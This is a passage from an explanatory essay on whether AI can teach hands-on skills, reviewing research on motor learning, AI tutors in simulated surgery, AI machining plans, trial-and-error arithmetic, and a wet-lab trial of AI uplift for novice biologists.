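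Telling learners what to look for also helps them. *Observational Learning* reports that beginners learn better if they know in advance what they are about to watch. A novice who watches a good tennis serve sees the whole body moving at once and may copy something unimportant. A few words can direct her attention to the height of the toss, and she can then see from the demonstration how high it should be.

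Watching seems to work best as an addition to practice. Friedman and Korman (2019), in *Observation of an expert model induces a skilled movement coordination pattern*, had 60 people practise a sequence of hand movements. Between attempts, some watched an expert's hand, while others watched random dots or did extra practice. Within one session, those who watched the expert began to coordinate their movements in a skilled way that normally takes long training. They were also practising, so the result does not show what watching alone could teach.

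### Whether skill rests on knowledge of facts

Philosophers disagree about whether a skilled person uses knowledge of facts at all. Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that knowing how to do something is more than applying known truths. Hubert Dreyfus went further and compared rules to training wheels, which a rider must eventually take off. On his view, experts see what to do and no longer follow rules.

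Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, reject this view. They point out that skilled people can choose when to use a skill and can make mistakes on purpose. Ryle's own example was a clown who trips as clumsy people do, but deliberately and at the right moment. Stanley and Krakauer argue that such control requires knowledge. An archer, for example, has to know that she can begin a shot by fitting an arrow to the bow.

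The best-known evidence against them comes from H.M., a patient whose brain surgery for epilepsy left him unable to form lasting memories of events. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although each day he did not remember having done it before. Many neuroscientists concluded that people can acquire a motor skill without retaining any facts about it.

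Stanley and Krakauer reply that somebody had to explain the task to H.M. again every day. In a later study, other patients with severe memory loss got better at using unfamiliar tools, but they also needed the instructions again each time. A tennis player who had to be told every morning what a racket was for would not count as skilled. Still, H.M. presumably heard much the same instructions each day, so the instructions cannot explain why he kept improving.

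Stanley and Krakauer accept that practice adds something other than knowledge. They call it motor acuity, meaning that movements become smoother and vary less from one attempt to the next. In their account, a coach uses words and demonstrations to convey an average version of an action, such as a tennis backhand, and the learner then refines it through practice. Knowledge remains useful after that for choosing between actions and learning new ones.

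Their claim is easy to misread because they count some things that nobody can fully describe as factual knowledge. For example, a boxer may be good at fighting left-handed opponents but able to explain how only by swinging his fists and saying "this is how you fight a southpaw". They regard this as knowledge of a fact, but someone listening by telephone would learn almost nothing from his explanation. So even if they are right that skill depends on facts, a teacher may not be able to convey those facts in words alone.

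van Dijk and Bongers (2013), in *Knowledge and skill*, object that Stanley and Krakauer still treat knowledge and skill as separate kinds of thing and give knowledge priority. They would prefer a theory that puts the two on an equal footing. Toner (2014), in *Knowledge of facts mediate “continuous improvement” in elite sport*, supports Stanley and Krakauer and argues that athletes rely heavily on factual knowledge to keep improving after they have become experts.

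Toner's view appears to conflict with Masters's warning about explicit rules, but the two writers may be talking about different facts. A concert pianist can decide to bring out the melody in her left hand without thinking about how each finger moves. Her decision depends on facts about the music that she could explain to a pupil. Masters expects thinking about the fingers to cause trouble, at least during a performance.

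### Learning to tie a surgical knot

The same division appears when a surgeon teaches a trainee to tie a knot. The surgeon can explain what the knot is for and the order of the loops. She can warn that crossing the second loop the wrong way produces a granny knot, which may slip, so the trainee can name and recognize the fault. She can also tell him to watch the edges of the wound instead of his fingers. A good book or an AI tutor could supply most of this.

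But the trainee has to pull the thread to find out how much tension will hold the wound closed without cutting into the tissue. An instructor who says "more gently" tells him which way to change but not what the right pull feels like, and that differs from one tissue to another. He also needs many repetitions before he can keep the thread tight with one hand while the other moves, or tie the knot while listening to the anaesthetist.

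Verbal instruction can still save a trainee some practice. Without a warning, he might tie granny knots for a week and then have to unlearn the habit. The saving may be small, since in the putting experiment people who read coaching books did no better after the first day than those who worked things out for themselves. But putting has an obvious goal and every miss is visible at once, whereas a bad knot may look sound until it slips. Instruction probably helps more when a trainee cannot see his own mistakes.

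The surgeon eventually has to stop pointing out every loose knot. If she always speaks first, the trainee may not learn to tell from the feel of the thread that a knot is slipping, which he will need to do when he operates without her.

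## Coaching by models that see the learner at work

A trainee surgeon practising knots at home has nobody to tell him if he crosses the second loop the wrong way. He could prop up his phone and ask a conversational model to watch. If such a model could do much of a coach's work, it could correct learners' movements without an experienced person in the room, and somatic knowledge would be less of a barrier.

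### The coaching loop

Coaching is a cycle. The coach watches or records an attempt, perceives what the learner did, works out the cause of any fault and puts a correction into words. The learner tries again, and the coach checks whether the correction worked. A model can fail at any of these steps.

Recording is the most obvious difficulty. A phone can film the trainee's hands but cannot measure how hard he pulls the thread, and his fingers may hide the knot as it tightens. A sensor in the practice pad could measure the pull, if somebody realized that it mattered and fitted one. A camera also misses faults inside the work, such as too little glue in a chair joint that looks perfect from outside.

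Even when the fault is on film, the model has to pick it out from several minutes of ordinary movement. A model that looks at only a few images a second may miss the moment when the loops cross. Finding the cause is harder, because a loose knot can come from a slack thread, a wrong loop or a hand that let go too early. A surgeon who isn't sure can feel the thread. A model can ask the trainee what he felt, but a beginner often doesn't know.

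The learner must then be able to act on the correction. Telling him to pull a fifth less hard is not much use if he cannot judge how hard he is pulling now. The correction also has to arrive in time. Speaking a sentence takes a second or two, and by then the thread may already have cut into the tissue, so advice on a quick movement can usually help only with the next attempt. Delay matters much less in slow work such as sanding a table.

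The learner still has to practise the new movement, and the last check can mislead him. A trainee who hears that his knots are loose may start pulling too hard. The knots will look tidier on camera, and the model may tell him he has solved the problem.

A system may be good at recognizing a learner's errors but bad at explaining how to correct them, and even if it does both well, the learner may not retain the skill. Researchers have mostly tested these abilities separately, on different systems.

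### Recognizing mistakes on video

Tests of recognition often use first-person video, recorded by a camera on the worker's head or glasses during a task such as cooking or assembling a tent. *Building Egocentric Procedural AI Assistant* (2025) tried several general video models on such recordings and concluded that they "cannot be directly applied" to detecting errors in a procedure. Better prompts helped, but the general models still did worse than two systems designed for the purpose. The paper suggests that the models had seen too few examples of people making mistakes. It also notes that an action can look correct and still be an error in context, as when a cook folds in the egg whites properly but before the flour.

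Those tests are almost a year old, and models have improved quickly since, so the results are weak evidence about the best models now. *Online Mistake Detection in Instruction-Conditioned Procedural Video* (2026) comes closer to coaching, because its systems have the task instructions and must catch mistakes while the video is still running. One version used separate components to identify each step, find when it happened and judge how well the person did it. The other did all of this in a single model and detected mistakes more accurately, particularly slips. A slip usually means trying to do the right thing but doing it wrongly, which is common in manual work.

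The range of activities has also grown. *EgoErrorVQA* (2026) covers errors in 31 kinds of activity, with questions like those a user might ask an assistant. But a model that scores well on such tests could still be an annoying coach. Suppose a learner gets 50 steps in every 1,000 wrong, and a model catches 90 per cent of these errors but also flags 10 per cent of the correct steps. It will give 45 justified warnings and 95 false ones. A beginner, unlike an experienced worker, would not know which warnings to ignore.

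Detecting a mistake also gives a learner less than a coach would. *Mistake Attribution* (2025) points out that most earlier research stopped at detecting mistakes or sorting them into a few categories. The available videos are rarely labeled with where in the picture the mistake is, or when it becomes impossible to undo. A joiner whose saw is drifting off the line needs a warning before that moment. *How to Correctly Make Mistakes* (2026) proposes a framework for making videos that contain mistakes, which may help with the shortage of examples.

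Some developers have put cameras into training rooms and laboratories. In *Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Vision Feedback to Improve Clinical Performance*, Kamboozia, Hannani and colleagues (2026) describe a study of 48 surgical technology students in which they tried a system that recognizes surgical instruments on camera. Naming an instrument is much easier than judging how a student handles it.

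*Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (2025) presents APEX, an assistant for laboratory and manufacturing work that uses mixed-reality goggles to display information over the wearer's view of the bench. Two of its developers carried out all the experiments, so these were not an independent test of whether newcomers could use it.

Goggles leave both hands free and can show a correction where the wearer is looking. But an assistant that prompts every step may help someone get through today's experiment without teaching them to do it alone. For a technician who will always wear the goggles, this matters only if something happens that the assistant doesn't recognize.

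### Planning how to make a simple part

To explain a correction, a coach needs to know what would work instead. Karvonen (2025), an AI researcher and former machinist, tested AI models for this kind of knowledge in *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks*. He showed several models a small brass part and asked each for a detailed plan for making it on a milling machine and a lathe, a job most machinists would consider routine.

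Most of the models failed before they got to the machining because they misread the picture, missing holes and flat faces or describing ones that were not there. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro identified most of the main features on about one attempt in four, which allowed Karvonen to examine its physical reasoning separately. Its plans still would not have worked. It often proposed clamping the part in a holder that covered the place for the next hole, then turning the holder round, which would have left the hole just as inaccessible. It also did not account for the risk that a long, thin part will bend or vibrate under the cutting tool. When Karvonen raised the problem, it suggested a standard remedy that could have made the bending worse.

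Experienced machinists have a solution that they commonly teach beginners, although it contradicts the usual textbook advice. Karvonen explains it in a few sentences, so it is relational knowledge. He doesn't think machinists are hiding such solutions. There are too many to write down, which is Collins's problem of the long list, and machinists find it quicker to teach in person. As with the goat puzzle, a later model might simply have read the published answer.

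His test is informal, since he used a single part and judged the plans himself. He has since tried newer models, including Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026. He reports that models have become somewhat better at seeing the part but that their spatial and mechanical reasoning has hardly improved.

A mechanical engineer who signs as Andy used a stricter method in *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts*. He gave models engineering drawings of two parts and checked each lathe plan against 30 to 50 pass-or-fail items. Some of the pieces of metal he offered were big enough for the part but too short to hold in the machine, and every model avoided them every time. But no model, including Claude Opus 4.6, produced a fully correct plan for the harder part. Some plans left out operations that the same model had used correctly elsewhere.

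Andy counts most plans that score under 100 per cent as failures, because one mistake usually spoils the steps that follow. He also let the models review their own plans, sometimes with 20 lines of hints about common mistakes, but the scores did not improve. This suggests that models may do poorly at the last step of the coaching loop, where they have to detect that their own advice was wrong.

Models do much better when they have an exact computer model of the part and can write programs to work on it. *MillBill* (2026) tested this on 100 parts from a public library. It simulated the machining and measured the share of each part's surface that ended up within a tenth of a millimetre of the design. An agent built on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, averaged 94.3 per cent, and one built on Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 83.0 per cent. The MillBill system, which leaves the geometry to conventional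 software and has a much smaller language model choose tools and operations, reached 97.4 per cent. It still reached 97.0 per cent with the language model switched off, so nearly all of its accuracy came from the conventional software.

A small error in the wrong place can ruin a part, so an average of 94.3 per cent doesn't mean that 94 parts in 100 would be usable. The simulation also left out clamping, bending, vibration and tool wear. Karvonen found models weakest on these matters, so his results and MillBill's can both be right. A model with good software can probably now handle the geometry of many parts, but the simulation gives little indication of what would happen when cutting real metal.

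None of these tests included a learner. A beginner at the lathe might hear the part start to vibrate, stop the machine and ask what to do, so a flawed adviser could be more useful to him than its plan alone would suggest. Or he might follow the plan and break something. Karvonen says his own early mistakes caused thousands of dollars of damage. Some faults also give no warning at the time, and he mentions badly applied waterproofing, which may lead to rot only years later, when neither the builder nor a model is still checking.

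### AI tutors in simulated surgery

The best evidence on learners comes from McGill University, where researchers have run several randomized trials with AI tutors in a brain surgery simulator. Students remove a virtual tumour with two instruments whose handles push back as tissue would. The simulator records force as well as movement, so the tutor has information a camera would miss. These tutors are much simpler than conversational AI: they compare a student's measurements with those of experts and give a prepared instruction when something is wrong.

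In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction*, Fazlollahi, Bakhaidar and colleagues (2022) divided 70 medical students into three groups. Between practice operations, 23 students received feedback from an AI tutor, 24 received it from an instructor who watched remotely, and 23 received none. All then performed a more realistic operation. A separate AI system rated each operation from −1 (novice) to 1 (expert).

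On the realistic operation, the AI score was 0.53 higher for students with the AI tutor than for those with a human instructor. But experts who watched recordings without knowing who had taught each student gave the two groups average ratings of 4.63 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI score included four measurements that the tutor had taught but the instructors did not know about. It also missed improvements in the instructors' students that the human ratings detected. Fazlollahi and colleagues acknowledge that either measure on its own could favour one group.

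The human ratings are the fairer measure of how well the students operated, although they covered the skills that the instructors had taught. On these ratings, the AI tutor did about as well as remote instructors. It also saved the instructors about 53 hours of work. Of the 23 students who used the tutor, 22 said they would like to learn from both it and instructors.

*Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills* (Yilmaz, Bakhaidar and colleagues, 2024), a later McGill study, compared an AI tutor that spoke during the operation with instructors in the same room. The instructors could not see the AI system's data on errors. The group taught by the AI did better during practice, but the researchers did not find a significant difference between the groups on the realistic operation.

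In *Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Human Instruction and Surgical Simulation Performance*, Giglio, Albeloushi and colleagues (2025) gave human instructors that data. They randomized 88 medical students and analysed results from 87. The AI system monitored every student and flagged an error when a measurement stayed well away from the expert standard for more than a second. One group heard the AI tutor's correction. A second group heard the same words from a trainee neurosurgeon beside them. In the third group, the trainee neurosurgeon saw the AI system's warnings but could give the advice in their own words.

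| Who spoke | Whose wording | Students analysed | Average score on the realistic operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tutor | AI tutor's | 30 | −0.35 |
| Human instructor | AI tutor's | 29 | −0.32 |
| Human instructor | Instructor's own | 28 | −0.14 |

The students whose instructor could choose the words did significantly better than both other groups, although their average was still on the novice side of the scale. All three groups relied on the same system to detect errors, so the difference probably came from what happened after detection. An instructor who can see the student may know which correction to give first and how to word it.

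The third group's results may also be explained by a better teacher, since one person taught that whole group and two others taught the second. The trial had no group with a human instructor who lacked the AI data, so it cannot show how much the data contributed. It also doesn't show that a machine cannot phrase advice well, because the AI tutor had a fixed set of sentences. A conversational model could reword a correction that the student had not understood, but none of these trials tested such a model.

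Students in the third group were taught better, but after the session they reported more feelings such as frustration and fear than the AI tutor's students, by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale, and found the task more mentally demanding. Only the AI tutor's students felt significantly more relieved or relaxed after practice than before. But in the 2022 trial, the students with human instructors felt more relaxed, so the difference may depend more on how students are taught than on whether a machine teaches them.

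Another side effect is that students may improve on what the tutor measures but get worse at something else. *AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies* reanalysed earlier data on 46 students and 14 skilled surgeons. According to Giglio and colleagues' summary, the AI curriculum harmed some aspects of the students' efficiency. Similarly, a violin pupil whose app measures only pitch could learn to play every note in tune but pay less attention to rhythm.

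*Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, a review of this research, combined four studies with 268 participants. It found that experts rated the AI-tutored students 0.20 points higher on average, but the certainty of this result is low. The AI-tutored students also spent more mental effort on how the teaching was delivered, as opposed to the task. The benefit is small, but even matching human instructors would be useful where they are scarce.

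These trials show that a machine can help beginners with a skill that depends partly on touch, if the equipment measures what their hands are doing. Most workshops have nothing like the McGill simulator. A violin teacher could fit a pressure sensor to a pupil's bow, but somebody would have to collect readings from good players before a tutor could say what the pressure should be.

The evidence on retention is much thinner. Fazlollahi and colleagues describe their realistic operation as a test of learning and retention, but it followed directly after practice. In the 2025 trial, everything took place in one 90-minute session. The researchers switched off the feedback for the sixth practice operation, and the groups' overall scores no longer differed significantly. Giglio and colleagues suggest that the students were tired. The students may also have come to depend on constant correction, as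 the guidance hypothesis predicts. Neither explanation fits well, because the third group was ahead again on the realistic operation, which came later and also had no feedback.

Giglio and colleagues say that studies are in development to test whether the skill transfers to animal tissue. Researchers would also need to test the students again some weeks later to see whether they retained the skill.

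## Supplying know-how or speeding up trial and error

The McGill tutors taught students to work more like experts and pointed out errors soon after the students made them. Outside a simulator, a learner may get only one of these kinds of help. An adviser who knows what experts know can spare her some failures, but one who doesn't know the answer may still help her work out why an attempt failed, so that she can start the next one sooner.

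Merle Tuve, a leading American experimental physicist of the 1930s, decided to build a cyclotron, a machine that accelerates atomic particles. Lawrence's group at Berkeley had published many papers on the cyclotron, but Dennis recounts that builders elsewhere often could not make one work without one of Lawrence's students. Tuve wanted that know-how, so he brought a Berkeley graduate to Washington. Tuve could probably have diagnosed his own failures, but the graduate had presumably seen many of them already.

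### A potter's 40 attempts

Suppose a potter is trying to reproduce an old glaze. The time she needs is roughly

T = N × (m + d)

where N is the number of attempts, m is the time to make each one, and d is the time to work out what went wrong and decide what to change. Without help she needs 40 attempts, each with three days of making and two of diagnosis. An adviser's know-how might halve the number of attempts, while help with diagnosis might cut that step to half a day.

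| Help | Attempts | Making (days each) | Diagnosis (days each) | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 3 | 2 | 200 |
| Know-how | 20 | 3 | 2 | 100 |
| Faster diagnosis | 40 | 3 | 0.5 | 140 |
| Both | 20 | 3 | 0.5 | 70 |

Know-how alone saves 100 days and faster diagnosis alone saves 60, but together they save only 130, because know-how leaves the potter fewer failures to diagnose. Faster diagnosis also doesn't shorten the time she spends making each attempt, so 40 attempts would take 120 days even if she understood every failure instantly. If each attempt took 30 days to make, cutting diagnosis to half a day would reduce the total by less than 5 per cent, from 1,280 days to 1,220, while halving the number of attempts would still halve it.

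The model assumes that the potter makes one attempt at a time, that all attempts take equally long, and that the number she needs doesn't depend on how well she diagnoses her failures. The last assumption is the weakest, because a good diagnosis usually improves the next attempt. Help with diagnosis can therefore reduce the number of attempts as well as the time each one takes. Potters also fire many test pieces together, in which case N should count firings instead of pots.

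### Lost lessons, wrong advice and repetition

The arithmetic is wrong if attempts teach the learner nothing. A potter who changes the clay, the glaze and the firing at once learns little from a cracked pot. AI help can also remove failures that people would have learned from. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. Those without it made about three errors each and those with it made one, according to PPC Land. The AI group understood the library less well afterwards and was not significantly faster on average, although in the simple model fewer failures would be a clear gain.

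InfoQ (2026) reports that the trial had 52 participants, mostly junior engineers, and that the AI group scored 17 per cent lower on a quiz. Those who asked the AI about concepts scored 65 per cent or more, while those who had it write their code scored below 40 per cent. Participants seem to have chosen how to use the AI, so differences between them may explain some of this gap.

Wrong advice adds attempts. If a model cuts the potter's diagnosis time to half a day but its false leads add 18 attempts, she will finish later than she would have alone. She may not notice the delay. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026), a research review, describes a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers were about 19 per cent slower with AI but believed they were faster. In another experiment, on a small and well-defined task, programmers were 55.8 per cent faster with AI. Newer models may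 have removed the slowdown, but people may still misjudge how much an adviser is helping them.

Some skills need repetition however much the learner knows. If the potter needed 30 attempts to train her hands to throw a difficult shape, know-how could spare her at most ten of the 40 attempts, and the work would still take 150 days. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a website where programmers practise for contests. Among ordinary users, those whose records showed stronger signs of relying on AI improved more slowly. The study did not find this among users linked to elite competition teams, who may have used AI to add to their practice instead of replacing it. These are correlations, so slow learners may have turned to AI more often.

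### Good first guesses and learning from results

To find out whether a model supplies know-how or learns from results, researchers can examine its first proposal separately from its response to the outcome. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested this in simulated biology and chemistry experiments. In the biology task, language models had five rounds to find the genes that affected a cell in a particular way, choosing 128 genes per round. The models received the true results in some runs and results shuffled between genes in others.

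Shuffling the results made no difference to how well the models did. On one dataset, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found about 59 of the relevant genes with true results and 58 with shuffled ones. It apparently began with useful knowledge and learned almost nothing from its experiments.

Those models are old, and a newer one did better on a computing task. Chan and Mora Jimenez (2026), in *Prior or Feedback?*, asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro to choose settings for retraining a neural network that predicts the solutions of physics equations. Before seeing any results, its typical first choice beat 91.7 per cent of randomly chosen settings. When the researchers reassigned the scores of earlier attempts, its next choice changed in every case they tested, so the model was using the results, though not necessarily sensibly.

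Whether a model can learn from failure may depend on how much it already knows. In *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) had models write small programs for graphics chips and revise them over up to five rounds of feedback. The number of working programs generally rose from round to round in a common programming language but fell in a rare one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was tested here too, so the models' age cannot explain the whole difference between the studies. If this result holds more widely, an adviser without know-how will often give poor guidance on failures too.

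Conventional statistical methods can make many of the choices about later experiments. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes research on automated chemistry in which a language model combined with such a method did better than the method alone, particularly when the model supplied the early hypotheses. In some cases, though, the language model did as well or better by itself. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO*, tested AI agents on problems such as chip layout and molecular design, and found that numerical methods could effectively continue a search the agent had started. Telling the agents what the task was about generally helped, but giving them more specific prior knowledge helped less reliably.

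Choosing experiments well can save many attempts. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies of laboratories where software chooses experiments and machines carry them out. It measures the number of experiments separately from the speed of each one, and finds that the software typically reached a given result with a sixth of the experiments. At that rate, the potter would need about seven attempts instead of 40. But the studies usually compared the software with choosing experiments at random, which a competent potter would not do. Most of them also tested the software on existing data instead of running new experiments.

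### A robot dog and a beach ball

In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), a test with people and a physical machine, Claude helped more by supplying know-how than by helping with failures. Eight Anthropic employees, none of them robotics experts, formed two teams and tried to program robot dogs to fetch a beach ball. The team with Claude took about half as long on the tasks that both teams completed. Its greatest advantage was in connecting a computer to the robot, which could be done in several ways and about which some online information was wrong. The team without Claude dismissed the easiest method too early, and the organisers eventually gave that team a hint.

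Claude was less help in recognizing a nearly successful attempt. One member of the team using Claude had almost finished a program for tracking the robot's position, but the coordinates were reversed. The team switched to a different approach, failed, and then went back to fix the original. That team also wrote about nine times as much code as the other, some of it for side projects. The experiment is weak evidence of how much other people would gain, because it had only two teams and the participants were staff who used Claude every day.

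In a follow-up, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (*Project Fetch*, 2026) let Claude Opus 4.7 work alone. It completed four of the tasks in under ten minutes, compared with 181 minutes for the team that had used Claude and 361 for the other team. Much of its code worked the first time. But it could not control the robot precisely enough to bring the ball back, which required noticing how each push had gone wrong and adjusting the next. People using a handheld controller had learned to do this after some mistakes, although neither human team had written a program that could. Ilie and colleagues think current models could probably succeed with more time and supporting software.

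Human instruction can speed up diagnosis. *Context-Specific Instruction* (2025), an eight-week study, compared several ways of teaching beginners to find faults in programs. Those given examples about the code they were working on finished fastest and made the most correct repairs. A conversational model is well suited to giving such examples. In programming, however, the learner can immediately run the repaired code to see whether it works.

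### What learning by trial requires

Trial and error is practical only if each attempt takes little time and few resources, its results are visible, and the learner survives the mistakes. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) notes that in automated computer experiments, results must arrive soon enough to influence later attempts, and time spent waiting for a machine counts as much as time spent running the experiment. Even if a model answers in seconds, the learner must still wait for a kiln to cool.

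Learners can sometimes use a cheaper test in place of a full attempt. A potter can try a glaze on a small tile before using it on a large bowl, but the tile won't show whether the bowl will warp. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (Hur and Lee, 2026) proposes an AI system that would reduce the number of experiments and the cost of each, partly by predicting expensive measurements from cheap ones. The paper gives the example of judging the strength of printed metal from its hardness, and warns that a hardness test can miss hidden pores. Hur and Lee had not yet reported results from the system.

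A failure can also be invisible in the finished object. For example, a glaze may look perfect and still release lead into food. Some failures are too harmful to risk for the sake of learning, so surgeons practise on simulators before they operate on patients.

Nuclear work often lacks all three conditions. A failed attempt uses up material that is slow and costly to produce. Dennis notes that the United States used its uranium bomb in 1945 without testing the design first, because it would not have had enough uranium for another until January 1946. Results can also be hard to see. Discussing Iran, he argues that without a test the builders would not know whether their device worked, and a full test is difficult to hide. Some mistakes in handling nuclear material can kill the people who make them.

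Livermore could tolerate two failed tests because it did not have to make its own material. The first tests by the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all seem to have worked, so these countries' trial and error must have come earlier, in smaller tasks. The conditions for trial and error would have varied from task to task. The potter's model might describe one of these tasks, but it cannot describe a whole programme.

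### The time left for outsiders

Know-how and faster diagnosis would both shorten the delay that Dennis hopes other governments can use, but in different ways. Suppose a rival wants to sell a similar glaze before the potter succeeds. He hears about her work after her tenth failure and then needs 100 days to get ready.

| Help for the potter | Rival hears (day) | Rival ready (day) | Potter succeeds (day) | Rival's margin |
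|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 150 | 200 | 50 days early |
| Faster diagnosis | 35 | 135 | 140 | 5 days early |
| Know-how | 50 | 150 | 100 | 50 days late |
| Both | 35 | 135 | 70 | 65 days late |

With faster diagnosis, the failures happen closer together, so the rival hears about them sooner, which makes up for part of the time he loses. Know-how halves the number of failures but doesn't make the first ten happen sooner. If it removed most of the failures, the rival might never hear about the work. Similarly, a weapons programme that failed less often might buy less equipment and have fewer accidents, leaving less for outsiders to notice.

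In nuclear work, faster diagnosis saves little where attempts are slow and expensive. Know-how could save much more, but governments keep much of it secret. Other work may also determine how long a project takes. If a potter has to wait a year for her clay, learning the glaze in 70 days instead of 200 will not help her finish the bowls sooner unless she needs the clay to practise.

Outsiders also have to estimate how much time they have. Dennis thinks intelligence agencies misjudged Iraq's programme partly because they did not understand how skilled its people were. They apparently expected the Iraqis to start where other states had left off instead of repeating old methods. An agency that now judged a programme by its number of experienced staff could make the opposite mistake if AI was supplying some of the missing skill. It could also assume AI was helping when bad advice was slowing the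 programme down.

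## What wet-laboratory trials found and whether it carries over

To measure how much AI speeds up hands-on work, researchers have to compare people who have it with similar people who don't. The most direct comparison comes from a biology wet laboratory, where people handle liquids, cells and other physical samples. The researchers mainly worried that AI might help untrained people acquire skills they could misuse. Their results also bear on tacit knowledge, since biologists usually learn bench work beside someone who can already do it.

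### Eight weeks without a teacher

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people from the Boston area with very little laboratory experience and randomly split them into two groups. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could work in a fully equipped laboratory for four hours each weekday. One group, of 76 people, could use the internet, including YouTube. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that might have blocked some answers.

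Participants received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI, but no biology training. The researchers gave them a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to find a method and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The researchers blocked email and messaging so that participants couldn't ask an expert for help.

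The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping cells alive and growing, joining pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three made up the core sequence, which stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in keeping cells alive, where 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group (p = 0.059).

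That difference did reach statistical significance among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, at 79.7 per cent against 62.5 per cent. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who keep attending may differ from those who drop out, and the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the greater chance of a false positive. But the AI group also succeeded with the cells about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group had completed 21 of them.

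### What the null result leaves open

A null result is one in which researchers find no significant difference. It can mean that the treatment does nothing, or that the trial was too small to detect what it does. Hong and colleagues compared the groups with a risk ratio, the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it:

(4/77) / (5/76) = 0.79

A value of 1 would mean AI made no difference. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. If one more person in the AI group had finished, the two groups would have had almost the same success rate.

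The trial was so imprecise because the work was much harder than expected and few participants finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to finish. With so few successes, a trial of this size would miss a doubling of the odds of success nearly two times in three. The planned rates imply a risk ratio of about 2.1, which is inside the interval, so the trial did not rule out the relative benefit it was designed to detect.

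The result is more informative about the AI group's own success rate. Four of the 77 people in that group succeeded, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about 2 to 13 per cent. This is good evidence that mid-2025 models could not bring most novices to the end of the sequence in eight weeks, even if they helped a little.

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and people's ability. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of any benefit at 85.5 per cent.

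This estimate uses far more successes than the main comparison, and the team's other statistical models produced broadly similar results. But the team did the analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and it assumes that five tasks are a guide to all similar ones. The best guess from this estimate is a modest benefit. A benefit of three times or more looks unlikely for these AI models, users and tasks, but the estimate doesn't set a limit on what newer AI models or better-trained users could achieve.

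Multiplying 1.42 by itself for each stage of a long project would be a mistake, because the people who succeed at one task are often those who succeed at the next. The same model estimated a benefit of only 1.32 for the core sequence as a whole. The tasks also were not linked as they would be in a real project. Participants making the virus received DNA that the laboratory had prepared, so failing the previous task did not ruin this one.

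### Failed hands or wrong advice

Some people read the low success rates as proof of a tacit barrier. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, and their colleague Jon Sanders gave another explanation. They worked at the research organisations SecureBio and RAND, and went through the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models.

They concentrated on the DNA task. Before touching any samples, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable way to join them, both of which they could do on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right pieces, but only 12 went on to make the right product, so the rest appeared to have failed in the laboratory work.

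Many of the 56 had requested several pieces, some right and some wrong, and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 people made their last attempt with a combination and a method that could have worked. The success rate at the bench could therefore be as high as 41 per cent (12 of 29) instead of 21 per cent (12 of 56). The models had often given wrong advice about a matter that written instructions could have settled.

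This makes the trial weaker evidence for a tacit barrier, but it is still some evidence, because 17 of the 29 people who could have succeeded did not. The 29 may also have been more careful than the others, in which case the 41 per cent success rate is too high for novices in general. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that people who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench anyway. They report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so they expect that a new trial might find more benefit, but they did not run one.

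The cell culture results are more direct evidence against the idea that bench skills need a teacher. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard because people traditionally learn sterile technique, and how to judge the health of cells by eye, from a mentor. More than half of the internet group succeeded without a mentor or AI, though they had weeks to practise and videos to watch. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which agrees with the research on learning by watching.

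The AI group sent the models an average of 23 messages a day, but people who used the models more did no better with the cells. Neither did those who uploaded more pictures, and four in ten never uploaded any. The comparison between heavy and light users is hard to interpret, because people whose cells keep dying have more reason to ask for advice. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group came to think less of the models' help, while the internet group grew more convinced that AI would have helped them.

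### Better results on paper

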